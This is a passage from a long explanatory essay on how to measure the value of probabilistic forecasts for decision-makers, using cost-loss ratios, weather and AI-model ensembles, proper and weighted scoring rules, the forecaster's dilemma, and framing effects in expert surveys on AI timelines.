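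In one test, Richardson evaluated five-day-ahead forecasts of whether more than 1 mm of rain would fall in 24 hours, for the northern hemisphere outside the tropics in the winter of 2001–02. ECMWF's single forecast provided up to 40% of the value of a perfect forecast to users with an r of about 0.3, but none to users with an r below 0.2 or above 0.6. The ensemble's probabilities were worth more to every user and had value over a much wider range of r. Richardson (2000) reported in *Skill and relative economic value of the ECMWF ensemble prediction system* that, for many users, probabilities were worth more than a single forecast made closer to the date.

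The US weather service compared a single high-resolution forecast with an ensemble of 14 coarser ones that took about the same computing power. According to NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts*, a summary from the service's parent agency, the ensemble was better even 24 hours ahead for most users, except those with an r between 0.2 and 0.5. From 72 hours ahead, it was better for everyone. Zhu, Toth and colleagues argued the same in a 2002 journal article.

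A forecaster can also turn a single forecast into probabilities by looking up how often it has been right, as with the 40% and 4.7% above. This gives the same probability every time rain is forecast, whereas an ensemble's probabilities also reflect how predictable each day is. NOAA points out that, for this reason, the ensemble is more useful from 72 hours ahead even to the users whom the single forecast suits best.

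These studies also showed that a forecast with a good score can be useless to many people, and that some people can benefit from one with a bad score. In the 1998 data, ECMWF's single forecasts had positive skill for all four temperature events that Richardson examined, but they were worthless to users with an r above about 0.6.

The opposite happened with heavy rain (more than 20 mm in a day), which fell about 2% of the time. Five days ahead, the ensemble's Brier score was only 6% better than that of a forecaster who gave the base rate every day. Yet for the users they suited best, whose r was close to 0.02, the forecasts had about 60% of the value of a perfect forecast. The improvement in Brier score was small because the score is in effect an average over users with every possible r, and most of that range is far from 0.02.

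Real users seem to have low cost-loss ratios. Richardson lists published estimates of 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft and 0.125 for gritting roads. If these are typical, the Brier score understates the value of rare-event forecasts to the people most likely to use them. But there are only a handful of estimates, from a few trades, and Richardson says little is known about users' real costs and losses.

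Value falls as forecasts reach further ahead. In *Relative Economical Value of CMC Seasonal Forecasts*, Gagnon and Verret tested how well Canadian models forecast whether each season from 1969 to 1994 would be warmer, colder, wetter or drier than normal. For temperature, the highest V was 0.35, for colder-than-normal summers at an r of one third. For rain and snow, V never rose above about 0.09.

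### AI weather models

AI models now produce weather ensembles too, and their developers report relative economic value alongside accuracy. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) compared Google DeepMind's model with ECMWF's ensemble on the weather of 2019, using 50 runs of each. For a day of heat so extreme that it occurs about once in seven years, GenCast's forecasts were worth 1.9 times as much as ECMWF's to a user with an r of 0.05. For tropical cyclones, at an r of 0.01, they were worth 11% more one day ahead, 38% more at three days and 106% more at five.

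The older finding that probabilities beat a single forecast also holds for AI models. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026) added randomness to a model that makes a single forecast directly from raw observations, so that it produced an ensemble. Ten days ahead, the ensemble average's errors were 13.6% smaller than the original forecast's. The gain in value was much larger, with the highest V rising from 0.07 to 0.32 for unusually high and low temperature, wind and pressure. ECMWF's own ensemble was still considerably more accurate.

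Users with a very low r are still hard to serve. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) reports that its models gave little or no value below an r of 0.01 for rain, wind and large-scale pressure patterns. Ensemble size is one likely reason. With 50 runs, the smallest probability above zero is 2%, so the forecast cannot distinguish a 0.5% chance from a 1% chance. Richardson calculated that for rare events, ensembles of several hundred runs could still benefit users with low cost-loss ratios.

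Which of two models is more useful can also depend on the user. *Assessing The Real-World Economic Value Of Weather Forecasts Under Compounding Extremes* (Olivetti, Messori and colleagues, 2026) compared five-day-ahead forecasts from ECMWF's physics-based model and its AI model. In some southern European cities, the physics-based model caught more of the dangerous events, which made it the better choice for users whose protection was cheap. The AI model raised fewer false alarms and was better for users whose protection was expensive.

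Nearly all of these figures combine real forecasts with hypothetical users. They show what a user could have saved by following the rule, and many are upper limits because they are calculated with the threshold that turned out best for each user. Real users may not know their own r, and may not act even if they do.

### When one probability is enough

The cost-loss model gives a correct decision from one probability under three conditions. The event in the forecast must be the event that damages the user, the loss must be the same every time that event happens, and the user's only options must be full protection and none.

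A forecast often covers a slightly different event from the one that matters to the user. Suppose a shop's basement floods when more than 10 mm of rain falls, and moving the stock upstairs costs a tenth of what a flood would. Given a perfectly calibrated 5% chance of more than 20 mm, the shopkeeper would leave the stock where it is. But the chance of more than 10 mm might be 15%, in which case she should move it. She cannot calculate that 15% from the published forecast.

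The size of the event doesn't matter when the loss L is fixed. If the loss varies, a user who only wants the lowest average cost can set L to the average loss when the event happens, though this average may be very hard to estimate if losses have a fat tail.

The condition that protection is all or nothing can be relaxed if the loss is fixed, because one probability is still enough to work out the best partial protection. But people usually have several levels of protection to choose from because the damage varies in severity, so the all-or-nothing and fixed-loss conditions tend to fail together.

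Other assumptions in the basic model are easier to relax. If protection prevents only part of the loss, Richardson shows that the rule still works with r redefined as the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents. If the user prefers a small, certain cost to the risk of a large one, r becomes a ratio of utilities, which measure how much each outcome matters to the user. The threshold for protecting falls, but the user still needs only one probability. The model also assumes that protecting does not change the chance of the event. This is a safe assumption when the event is ice, but less so for a government whose policy might affect how AI develops.

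### When damage and protection come in degrees

Most damage does vary with the size of the event. *Flexible forecast value metric suitable for a wide range of decisions* (Laugesen, Thyer and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a river. Whether water will come over a levee is a yes/no question, but emergency services respond differently to minor, moderate and major floods, and a dam operator continuously adjusts releases to match the inflow.

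In their model, each dollar spent on protection prevents a fixed number of dollars of damage, until there is no damage left to prevent. If a dollar prevents five dollars of damage, r is 0.2, and an extra dollar is worth spending only if the chance that damage will exceed what the user has already covered is greater than 0.2. The user should therefore keep adding protection until that chance falls to r. This applies the earlier rule at every level of damage, so the user needs a curve of exceedance probabilities.

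Choosing the size of the labour ministry's support fund is a decision of this kind. Suppose each euro set aside costs the ministry 20 cents in forgone uses, and each euro missing when workers need it does one euro of harm. Then r is 0.2, and the fund should be large enough that need has a 20% chance of exceeding it. If forecasters see a 20% chance that more than 300,000 people will lose their jobs, and support is €10,000 a person, the fund should hold €3 billion. The calculation does not use the 20% chance of AGI.

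With this kind of protection, a fat tail affects the decision less than it affects the expected loss. In the earlier example of three worlds with the same 5% chance of losses above $10 billion, a user with an r of 0.01 would cover losses up to $17 billion if the tail index were 3 and up to $43 billion if it were 1.1. These amounts differ a good deal, but both are finite and neither depends on how bad the very worst years are. A government deciding whether to buy insurance against losses of any size would still need to know the expected loss.

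The simplest response from forecasters has been to issue probabilities for many thresholds, so that users can find the one that matters to them. Another is to warn about impacts instead of weather. Flood agencies grade warnings by the expected severity of the flood. The UK's Met Office sets the colour of a weather warning from a grid of likelihood against impact, so a yellow warning can mean either that minor disruption is likely or that severe disruption is possible but unlikely. The warning then reflects the size of the harm, but it combines two numbers into one colour, and someone with a very low r would want to know which kind of yellow warning it was.

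Smet, Termonia and Deckmyn (2012), in *Added economic value of limited area multi-EPS weather forecasting applications*, introduced a version of relative economic value for continuous forecasts. Laugesen and colleagues introduced a more general measure, "relative utility value", which lets the analyst specify how damage grows with the size of the event, how much protection the user can buy and how much the user dislikes risk. They prove that it equals V if the damage is fixed above a threshold, the user is neutral towards risk, the forecasts are yes or no, the comparison is with the base rate, and protection prevents the whole loss.

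They tested it on river-flow forecasts for a site on the upper Murray River in Australia. In the first week, the forecasts' peak value was over 80% of that of a perfect forecast, whether the user faced a yes/no decision, a choice between five levels of flow or a continuous decision. At longer ranges, the peak fell to about 70% for the yes/no decision, 60% for the five levels and 50% for the continuous decision. An analyst who modelled a dam operator's decision as a yes/no choice would therefore overestimate the forecasts' best-case value.

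For other users, the error was in the opposite direction. In the second week, the forecasts had negative value for yes/no decisions if r was above 0.6, but positive value for graded decisions. Risk aversion hardly mattered when the threshold was a moderately high flow, but it began to matter above a threshold that the river exceeded only 2% of the time, where the possible damage was much larger. All these results come from one site and an invented damage curve, so the pattern is more informative than the exact figures.

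Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Evaluating Weather Forecasts from a Decision Maker's Perspective*, asked whether graded losses would change the choice between two forecasting systems. They compared ECMWF's ensemble with an AI ensemble on 2021 weather, using invented but plausible costs. One task was to protect crops from frost, where the loss rose steadily as the temperature fell over a three-degree range. Another was to decide how much wind power to promise the grid, with 11 options and a penalty for falling short.

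The two systems scored similarly on the usual accuracy measures. On the frost task, the AI system was better at anticipating the costs for hardy plants, which die only at low temperatures, but its advantage shrank or reversed for more sensitive ones. For wind power one day ahead, the AI system was slightly worse by the standard scores, yet the decisions based on it cost slightly less. So the forecast with the better score, even a score for the whole distribution, may not be the better one for a particular job.

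Losses can depend on past errors too. Olivetti and colleagues assumed that losses compound when forecasts miss several events in a row and that users lose trust after repeated false alarms. These assumptions often changed which system performed better.

The more realistic measures require more information. Laugesen, Thyer and colleagues, who developed relative utility value, acknowledge in *Software library to quantify the value of forecasts for decision-making* (2026) that it is harder to use than V and needs more inputs. One of these is a damage curve, which for a river can come from flood surveys. There is no equivalent record for the effects of AI on employment.

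### Which AI decisions fit the model

Some decisions about AI come close to meeting the three conditions. Suppose a European software company runs its product on one American AI model. Keeping a second supplier's model ready costs €50,000 a year, and losing access without a backup would cost about €1 million. The company's r is 0.05, so it should pay for the backup if the chance of losing access in the next year is above 5%. It does not need a distribution as long as the loss does not depend much on how long access is cut off.

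It does need a question about the right event. The expert panel's question on government restrictions would not work, because the US suspension of foreign access to Anthropic's models did not count toward it. The company could have had a perfect forecast on that question and still lost its service.

The model also roughly fits decisions about whether to buy insurance that pays a fixed sum if a named event happens, prepare for a law that might pass by a certain date, or run a safety test before a release. In each case, someone has a yes/no choice and a fairly stable idea of how much they would lose by being unprepared.

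Even if the labour ministry only has to choose whether to open a fund of fixed size, its decision does not fit the cost-loss model, because "AGI by 2030" is the wrong event. A yes/no question about whether more than 100,000 people will lose their jobs to AI by 2030 would suit that decision much better. Decisions about how much to spend on retraining, computing capacity or safety research are matters of degree, so no single threshold is enough for them.

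The bigger difference from weather is that AI milestones do not repeat. Richardson could count hits and false alarms across half the globe for a whole winter. AGI will arrive at most once, so there is no base rate s, hit rate H or false-alarm rate F from which to calculate V for a forecast of it. Even V's baseline cannot be calculated, because whether "always protect" or "never protect" is cheaper depends on s.

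Small samples also give imprecise estimates of value. If the true hit rate is 0.6, the 95% range for the estimate is about 0.5 to 0.7 after 100 events, but 0.3 to 0.9 after ten. With ten events and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, the estimated peak value of the warnings could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. Laugesen and colleagues had more than 20 years of monthly forecasts, and some of their value curves were still jagged because there were too few events.

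Pooling unrelated questions gives a large enough sample, but the resulting V doesn't apply to any real user. Someone could set s to the share of yes/no questions on Metaculus that resolve yes, and estimate H and F from the platform's record. V would then be the value of the forecasts to a person who faces the same costs and losses on every question, from ransomware to elections.

An analyst can't get around this with a general measure of accuracy either. The US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) has a demonstration tool that converts weather models' average errors into dollars saved, without counting hits or false alarms. Its developers warn against using the figures for budget planning. Inferring the value of an AGI forecast from a forecaster's Brier score on other subjects would be a much larger extrapolation.

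The model also works outside meteorology when events recur. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation* (2026) applies it to epidemics, some of which, like influenza, recur every year. Some AI events also recur, such as service failures, security breaches and new models passing a benchmark. Companies that face these events could keep records as weather services do and, after some years, calculate what their forecasts are worth.

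For a one-off milestone, the rule of acting when p exceeds r still holds, but the user must take the probability on trust. The closer p is to r, the more accurate the forecast needs to be. If the software company gets a 20% forecast and its r is 0.05, it should pay for the backup unless the true chance is less than a quarter of the forecast. If its r is 0.18, an overestimate of a few percentage points would change the decision, and the forecaster's record on other questions is unlikely to be precise enough to rule that out.

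## From yes/no thresholds to full distributions and weighted scores

Forecasters can recover much of what one yes/no question leaves out by answering several at different thresholds. A platform that asks whether yearly losses from some hazard will pass $10 billion can also ask about $1 billion and $100 billion. Each answer is a point on the exceedance curve, which shows the chance that losses pass each possible size. With enough questions, the points approximate the whole distribution, so yes/no and distributional forecasts differ partly in how many questions are asked.

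The exceedance curve also contains the expected loss. For any quantity that cannot be negative, the average equals the area under the curve:

expected loss = ∫ P(loss > x) dx, from zero upwards.

Suppose a loss is equally likely to be $0, $1, $2 or $3. The chance that it is at least $1 is 75%, at least $2 is 50%, and at least $3 is 25%. Those chances add up to 1.5, which is also the average loss in dollars.

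### A ladder of three questions

Suppose forecasters put the chances that yearly losses pass $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion at 50%, 10% and 2%. Losses can't be more likely to pass a larger amount than a smaller one, so these answers limit the chances for the amounts in between. For example, the chance of passing any amount between $10 billion and $100 billion must be between 2% and 10%, though the answers don't determine its exact value.

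| Part of the loss | Height of the curve | Least it can add to the expected loss | Most it can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $1bn | 50% to 100% | $0.5bn | $1bn |
| $1bn to $10bn | 10% to 50% | $0.9bn | $4.5bn |
| $10bn to $100bn | 2% to 10% | $1.8bn | $9bn |
| Total up to $100bn | | $3.2bn | $14.5bn |

The expected loss is at least $3.2 billion. From the $10 billion question alone, we could conclude only that it is at least $1 billion, which is the threshold multiplied by the probability of reaching it.

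The upper figure of $14.5 billion leaves out the part of any loss above $100 billion. If losses there follow a power law with tail index α, that part adds 2% of $100 billion/(α − 1) to the expected loss. If α is 1.5, it adds $4 billion, and the expected loss is between $7.2 billion and $18.5 billion. If α is 1.1, it adds $20 billion, and the expected loss is between $23.2 billion and $34.5 billion. The two ranges do not overlap, so the estimate depends more on the losses assumed above the top threshold than on all the uncertainty the questions leave below it.

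Asking about more thresholds in the middle would narrow the range. If forecasters also gave a 5% chance of passing $30 billion, the limits on the part below $100 billion would tighten from $3.2–14.5 billion to $3.8–11 billion, but the part above $100 billion would not change.

A rung at $1 trillion would help only if forecasters could estimate very small probabilities well enough to tell them apart. Given a 2% chance of passing $100 billion, the yearly chance of passing $1 trillion is about 1 in 1,600 if α is 1.5 and about 1 in 630 if α is 1.1. Forecasters also cannot extend the pattern of the lower rungs, where losses ten times as large are five times as rare. That pattern corresponds to a tail index of 0.7, and if it continued forever, the expected loss would be infinite.

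Some users need only the part of the curve below $100 billion, the ladder's highest threshold. One is a government whose losses above that point fall on someone else. Another is a user who buys protection dollar by dollar with a cost-loss ratio, r, of 0.1, and who should cover losses up to $10 billion. A user with an r of 0.01 should cover more than $100 billion, but the ladder does not show how much more.

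Insurers already work with exceedance curves. If a reinsurer agrees to pay the part of a loss between $10 billion and $100 billion, its expected payout is the area under the curve between those two points, which here is between $1.8 billion and $9 billion. Prediction markets can also offer a ladder of contracts at different thresholds, as Kalshi's template for ARC-AGI-2 scores allows. Such a ladder gives traders a reason to correct inconsistent prices. If the contract for "above 60%" costs more than the one for "above 50%", a trader can make a riskless profit by buying the cheaper contract and selling the more expensive one.

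Taleb objects that copying an open-ended payoff with yes/no bets takes an infinite series of them, at which point the prediction market has become a financial market. A finite ladder of bets can still give partial protection. Someone facing the losses in the example could set aside $1 billion and buy contracts that pay $9 billion if losses pass $1 billion and another $90 billion if they pass $10 billion. This would cover any loss up to $100 billion, but not the part of a larger loss above that amount. At fair prices it would cost $14.5 billion, the upper limit in the table.

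The thresholds in a series of questions can be dates instead of sizes. For example, the chances that AGI arrives by 2028, 2030 and 2035 outline a distribution of arrival dates. But adding thresholds only gives more detail about the quantity in the question, and for the labour ministry that is still the wrong quantity.

### Scoring a whole distribution

Once forecasters give whole distributions, a platform needs a way to score them. One of the most popular is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, describe as the Brier score summed over all thresholds. If F(z) is the forecaster's probability that the quantity will be no larger than z, and the quantity turns out to be y, then

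CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if y is no larger than z and 0 otherwise. At each z, the expression inside the integral is the Brier score of a yes/no forecast. Lower is better, and the score is proper.

The CRPS is in the same units as the quantity being forecast, and lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives only a single number, the score is the distance between that number and the outcome. Suppose one forecaster says that a loss will be $5 billion and another says that every loss from zero to $10 billion is equally likely. If the loss is $4 billion, the first scores $1 billion and the second about $0.93 billion. If every loss from zero to $10 billion really is equally likely, the first averages $2.5 billion and the second about $1.67 billion, so the forecaster who stated her uncertainty does better on average.

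The CRPS gives credit for near misses. Under the logarithmic score that Metaculus uses, two forecasters who both gave the true value almost no chance score equally badly, even if one forecast was much closer to it.

An ordinary Brier score is always between 0 and 1, however large the disaster, so a forecaster's average score settles fairly quickly, and Taleb classes the score as thin-tailed even when the quantity in the question is not. He regards this as a defect because a real record of profits and losses would need far more observations to settle. The CRPS has no upper limit, so if losses have a fat tail, one enormous year can outweigh decades of ordinary ones in a forecaster's average.

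A platform's choice of scale also determines how much errors in each range count. In dollars, the range from $10 billion to $100 billion is ten times as wide as the range from $1 billion to $10 billion, so an equally large error in the probabilities counts ten times as much in the higher range. On a logarithmic scale, errors in the two ranges count equally.

The threshold-weighted CRPS makes that decision explicit. It multiplies the Brier score at each threshold by a weight, w(z), before summing:

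weighted CRPS = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

Using a logarithmic scale is the same as setting w(z) to 1/z. A ministry that cared only about job losses above 100,000 could set the weight to 1 above that number and 0 below it. The score stays proper because each Brier score in it is proper and the weights do not depend on the outcome.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Looking only at the disasters that happened and who predicted them doesn't show who is good at predicting disasters. If a platform scored forecasters only on the AI incidents that happened, their best strategy would be to give every possible incident a probability of 100%, because they would lose no points for incidents that never happened.

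Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma and show how large the effect can be in a simulation with 10,000 outcomes. Each outcome was the sum of a part that a good forecaster could know in advance and a larger part that nobody could know. The "perfect" forecaster knew the first part and gave the correct distribution around it. The "unconditional" forecaster knew only the long-run distribution and gave that every time. The "extremist" knew as much as the perfect forecaster but added 2.5 standard deviations to every forecast.

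| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, largest 5% of outcomes only | Weighted CRPS, all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist scored by far the worst on all the outcomes but the best on the largest 5% alone. The last column gives weight only to thresholds above the cutoff for the largest 5%, but it covers every outcome, including the ordinary ones on which the extremist raised a false alarm. In that column the perfect forecaster is first again, though only just ahead of the unconditional one.

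The two approaches differ in whether they weight outcomes or thresholds. Lerch and colleagues cite a proof that weighting by outcome makes any proper score improper. A forecaster then does best to multiply their honest distribution by the weights, so one who will be scored only if losses pass $100 billion does best to answer as though they certainly will.

The same thing happened with real forecasts. They compared four statistical models of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. Over the whole record, the best model let its estimate of economic volatility change over time. Its CRPS for growth in the current quarter was 0.292, against 0.330 for a simpler model with constant volatility. On the roughly 10% of quarters with the weakest growth, the simpler model was slightly better on CRPS and much better on the logarithmic score. The selected quarters also produced an absurd result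 for inflation, in which all four models seemed better at forecasting a year ahead than at forecasting the current quarter. With the threshold-weighted score, the model with changing volatility again beat the simpler one.

Outside statistics, people often judge forecasters only by the disasters that happened. After the 2008 financial crisis, newspapers celebrated the economists who had predicted it, usually without asking how many other crises they had predicted. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court sentenced six scientists to six years in prison for failing to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court cleared them in 2015. By that standard, someone who predicts an AI catastrophe every year will look prescient if one happens.

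The comparison can mislead even when everyone is honest. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday, and whose managers then ask whether anyone forecast the rush. Even a perfectly calibrated forecast will look too low, because the managers check it only on days when demand was unusually high. Sorting the cases by forecast avoids this problem. The shop could check how often strawberries ran out on days when the forecast chance was above 20%, and a platform could do the same for AI incidents.

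### What the Brier score assumes about users

Even when a platform scores every case, the score involves an assumption about who uses the forecasts. In the cost-loss model, protecting against an event costs a user a fraction r of the loss it would prevent, and the user protects when the stated probability is above r. Compared with someone who knew the future, the user wastes a fraction r of that loss by protecting when nothing happens, and loses an extra 1 − r of it by failing to protect when the event happens.

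The Brier score is twice the average of these costs over users whose r is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Under the 20% forecast of AGI by 2030, users with an r of 0.2 or more are unprotected. If AGI arrives, the average cost is 0.32, so the Brier score is 0.64. If AGI does not arrive, only users with an r below 0.2 have wasted money, so the average cost is 0.02 and the Brier score is 0.04.

Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, trace this result to work in the 1960s and to a 1989 paper by Mark Schervish. More generally, every proper score for a yes/no question is an average over users, and the scores differ only in how much weight they give to users at each r. The logarithmic score gives a user with an r of 0.02 about 13 times the weight of a user with an r of 0.5, so Metaculus' scores depend more than Brier scores do on users for whom protection is cheap. Accuracy,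 the share of correct yes/no calls, gives all the weight to users with an r of exactly one half.

A score averaged over all users can rank two forecasters in the wrong order for a particular user. The software company described earlier can pay €50,000 a year for a backup AI supplier or risk losing €1 million, so the backup is worth buying if the chance of losing access is above 5%. If the true chance is 6%, forecaster A's estimate of 4% is closer than forecaster B's 12%, but only B's estimate would lead the company to buy the backup.

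| | Forecaster A (4%) | Forecaster B (12%) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected Brier score | 0.0568 | 0.0600 |
| What the company does | Goes without a backup | Pays for the backup |
| Company's expected cost | €60,000 | €50,000 |

A's forecast is closer to the true chance and has the better Brier score, but the company should follow B's. The company's r is 0.05, and only B's forecast is on the same side of 5% as the true chance.

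A should still get the better score. Its error misleads only users with an r between 0.04 and 0.06, while B's misleads everyone with an r between 0.06 and 0.12, some of them badly. For example, a second company that faces the same possible loss, but would have to spend €100,000 on a backup, should go without one. It would spend the €100,000 if it followed B's forecast, but would have an expected cost of €60,000 if it followed A's.

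But if every user of the forecasts had an r between 0.03 and 0.06, B's forecast would mislead nobody and A's would mislead most of them. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of the Brier score for such cases that averages only over a plausible range of r. The scorer moves any probability outside that range to the nearest end of it. For users between 0.03 and 0.06, a forecast of 40% counts as 6%, because all of them would act on either forecast.

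They tried it on four models that estimate a woman's risk of breast cancer. Doctors may prescribe the drug tamoxifen as a preventive when the risk is high enough, but guidelines put the threshold anywhere from 1.66% to 3%. Three of the models had a Brier score of 0.0263, where lower is better, and the fourth, which its developers had adjusted to a threshold of 2%, scored 0.0415. Within the range from 1.66% to 3%, the fourth model was the best, with an average loss about 18% lower than the others', but a hospital that chose by the ordinary Brier score would have rejected it.

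The narrower score doesn't penalize forecasters for being careless outside the range. Someone who believes the chance is 40% gets the same score for saying 6% or 90%. The forecasts may therefore badly mislead readers whose r is outside the range.

### Comparing forecasters by the decisions they support

When the users' costs are unknown, Ehm and colleagues suggest plotting each forecaster's average cost against r. They call this plot a Murphy diagram, after Allan Murphy. If one forecaster's curve is lower everywhere, that forecaster is at least as good for every user and under every proper score. If the curves cross, which forecaster is better depends on the user.

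Curves often cross. In an artificial example with ten forecasters and 21 events, one forecaster was better at every r in only three of the 45 possible pairs. Real data can give a clearer ranking. Over 186 quarters, the professional forecasters surveyed by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia did better at every r than a model that used only interest rates when estimating the chance that the US economy was shrinking in the current quarter. The difference was statistically clear only for small r.

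More recently, Feng, Qian and Tang (2025), in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, define the "informativeness gap" of one forecaster over another as the largest advantage that its forecasts give in any decision, with the stakes capped so that decisions are comparable. Each pair of forecasters has two gaps, one in each direction. If A's gap over B is large and B's gap over A is close to zero, A is clearly the better choice.

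Feng and colleagues tested four AI models, all well behind today's best, on questions about rain and the price of Bitcoin. On one rain question, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had a better Brier score than Alibaba's Qwen-Plus (0.232 against 0.252), but Qwen-Plus was slightly better calibrated. Gemini's largest advantage was 0.215 and Qwen-Plus's was 0.082, so they preferred Gemini. On a Bitcoin question, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini were almost level on both Brier score and calibration, but Gemini's largest advantage was 0.118 and GPT-4o mini's was 0.042.

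Across ten questions and 60 pairs of models, more than 80% of pairs had at least one gap of 0.05 or less, so one model in the pair would never be much worse than the other for any user. Feng and colleagues also found that standard calibration methods often made a model's forecasts less useful for some decision, even as its calibration improved.

The rain example shows a weakness of the gap, which considers every conceivable decision and so can depend on one that nobody faces. Gemini's largest advantage was for a user who acts only when the chance of rain is above 65%. Qwen was better for users with thresholds below about 50%, and the real cost-loss ratios that Richardson listed are all far lower than that. If those are typical, the model with the smaller gap would be the better choice for most real users.

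### Whose payoffs, and how many disasters

These results make a payoff-weighted score possible for AI questions, though someone has to choose the weights. Ehm and colleagues point out that the CRPS is a sum over both thresholds and users, so a scorer can put separate weights on how large an outcome is and on how cheaply people can protect themselves against it.

Medical guidelines supplied the weights for tamoxifen. Nothing similar exists for a question about jobs lost to AI, which might interest a labour ministry, an insurer, a trade union and an AI company. An underestimate may hurt the ministry most, while a company planning its hiring might lose more from a false alarm. A platform that adopted the ministry's weights would rank forecasters by their usefulness to the ministry, and that ranking could mislead the company. Setting the ministry's weights is also a political judgement, because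 it means weighing the harm a month without support does to a worker against what the money would otherwise buy.

Whoever chooses the weights should publish them before the forecasts come in. A sponsor who chooses them afterwards can favour a particular forecaster, and choosing them after a disaster brings back the forecaster's dilemma. Ehm and colleagues agree that anyone who pays forecasters should disclose the scoring rule, but note that users' costs are often unknown or confidential.

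Leaving payoffs out of the score is often better. If forecasters give a full distribution and a platform scores it with an ordinary proper scoring rule, each user can apply their own payoffs to the same forecast. The case for weighting the score is strongest when one sponsor pays for the forecasts and wants forecasters to concentrate on the part of the distribution that affects its decision.

Weighting does not make up for a lack of data. In tests with 100 observations from a fat-tailed distribution, Lerch and colleagues compared a forecast that partly captured the tail with one that missed it. As they moved the weight further into the tail, the weighted scores became less likely to identify the better forecast and more likely to rank the worse one higher. Once the threshold for weighting is above every observation, the forecaster who gave the lowest probability to extreme outcomes always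 gets the best score. They found that weighted scores were often no better than unweighted ones at telling good forecasts from bad. The theoretical reason they give is that when one of two forecasts is exactly right, the most powerful test for finding out which uses the logarithmic score on all the data.

This problem is serious at the highest threshold, losses above $100 billion. Suppose the true yearly chance of such losses is 2%, and one forecaster says 2% while another says 0.1%. The second forecaster will get the better score if no such year occurs in the next 20, which has a two in three chance, and the first will otherwise. It would take about 870 years for the average difference between their scores to reach twice its standard error, by the same calculation that gave 340 questions for telling a 70% forecast from a 60% one.

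Pooling data across countries can shorten the wait. Fifty countries with independent risks would produce 870 country-years of data in under 18 years. Pooling would work poorly for losses from AI, because a fault in one widely used model could affect many countries in the same year.

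## Experiments on how the form of a question changes the answer

Experiments suggest that people often work out a number on the spot, and that the form of the question affects which number they reach. Scoring rules and ladders of thresholds, however, assume that forecasters already hold probabilities. Researchers measure the effect of form by asking the same question in two forms, either to comparable groups or to the same people. In surveys of AI researchers, a change of wording moved the expected date of human-level AI by about 70 years. In a survey of the public, a change of format cut the estimated chance of human extinction by a factor of 750,000.

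### Two dates for nearly the same milestone

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In October 2025 she wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods that the 2024 results were "coming soon", and the newest published figures were still from 2023. The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those contacted.

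AI Impacts sends most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, which leaves room for more questions and for several versions of the same one. For questions about dates, it asks some respondents for the year by which an outcome reaches a given probability ("by what year is the chance 50%?") and others for the probability by a given year ("what is the chance by 2036?"). Each respondent gets the same form throughout.

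If people's beliefs did not depend on the form of the question, the group asked for a year and the group asked for a chance would agree at the median. For example, if half the respondents think AI will more likely than not reach some milestone by 2030, then the median year for a 50% chance is 2030, and the median chance for 2030 is 50%.

The two groups disagreed in 2016. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* gives the example of AI that can classify images. The group asked for years put the 50% point at 2020, but the group asked for probabilities gave a 50% chance by 2026. Someone who saw a 50% chance by 2020, and the same chance each year until it happened, should have given about 80% by 2026. Only 352 researchers took part that year and few of them were asked about any one milestone, so part of this gap may be due to chance.

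Forecasts also differ with the definition of human-level AI. One version of the question asks when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other asks when machines could be built to do the same for every occupation. In 2016 the median answers were 2061 and 2138, respectively. In 2023 the answer for "every task" was 2047, and Sarma and colleagues put the gap between the two versions at more than 69 years, which places "every occupation" at about 2116.

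The answers are also in the wrong order. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date for occupations should not be later than the date for tasks.

The order of the questions may also affect the answers. The question about every occupation follows questions about particular jobs, so respondents have just been thinking about specific work that is hard to automate. The word "occupation" may bring to mind laws, customers and employers too, even though the question is only about what machines could do. The survey doesn't separate these explanations.

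Low response rates matter less for these gaps than for the dates themselves. Women were about two-thirds as likely to take part as the average person contacted, and researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates, who tended to expect human-level AI sooner, were also less likely to reply. Such differences can bias every date in the survey, but they cannot explain why two randomly chosen groups of respondents gave different dates.

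### Which dates came closer

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) noted that nobody could tell which framing in the 2016 survey was more accurate. By 2023 Alexander could check some of the survey's 32 narrower milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay. Using the median year for a 50% chance, he found that the 2016 panel had been too early on six milestones and too late on six. AI classified images in 2021, so the group that gave years was closer on that milestone.

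The 2022 panel did much worse on the same questions. Nine of the 32 milestones had happened by 2023, all of them earlier than the median forecast. Eight came before the year by which the experts had given them only a 10% chance of happening. Scoring only the milestones that have happened can make good forecasts look too late, because early events are counted first (the forecaster's dilemma). But if the experts had been well calibrated, only about three of the 32 milestones would ever come before their 10% dates. Three of the nine had happened before the survey, including a 2019 win over professional poker players, so some respondents were out of date.

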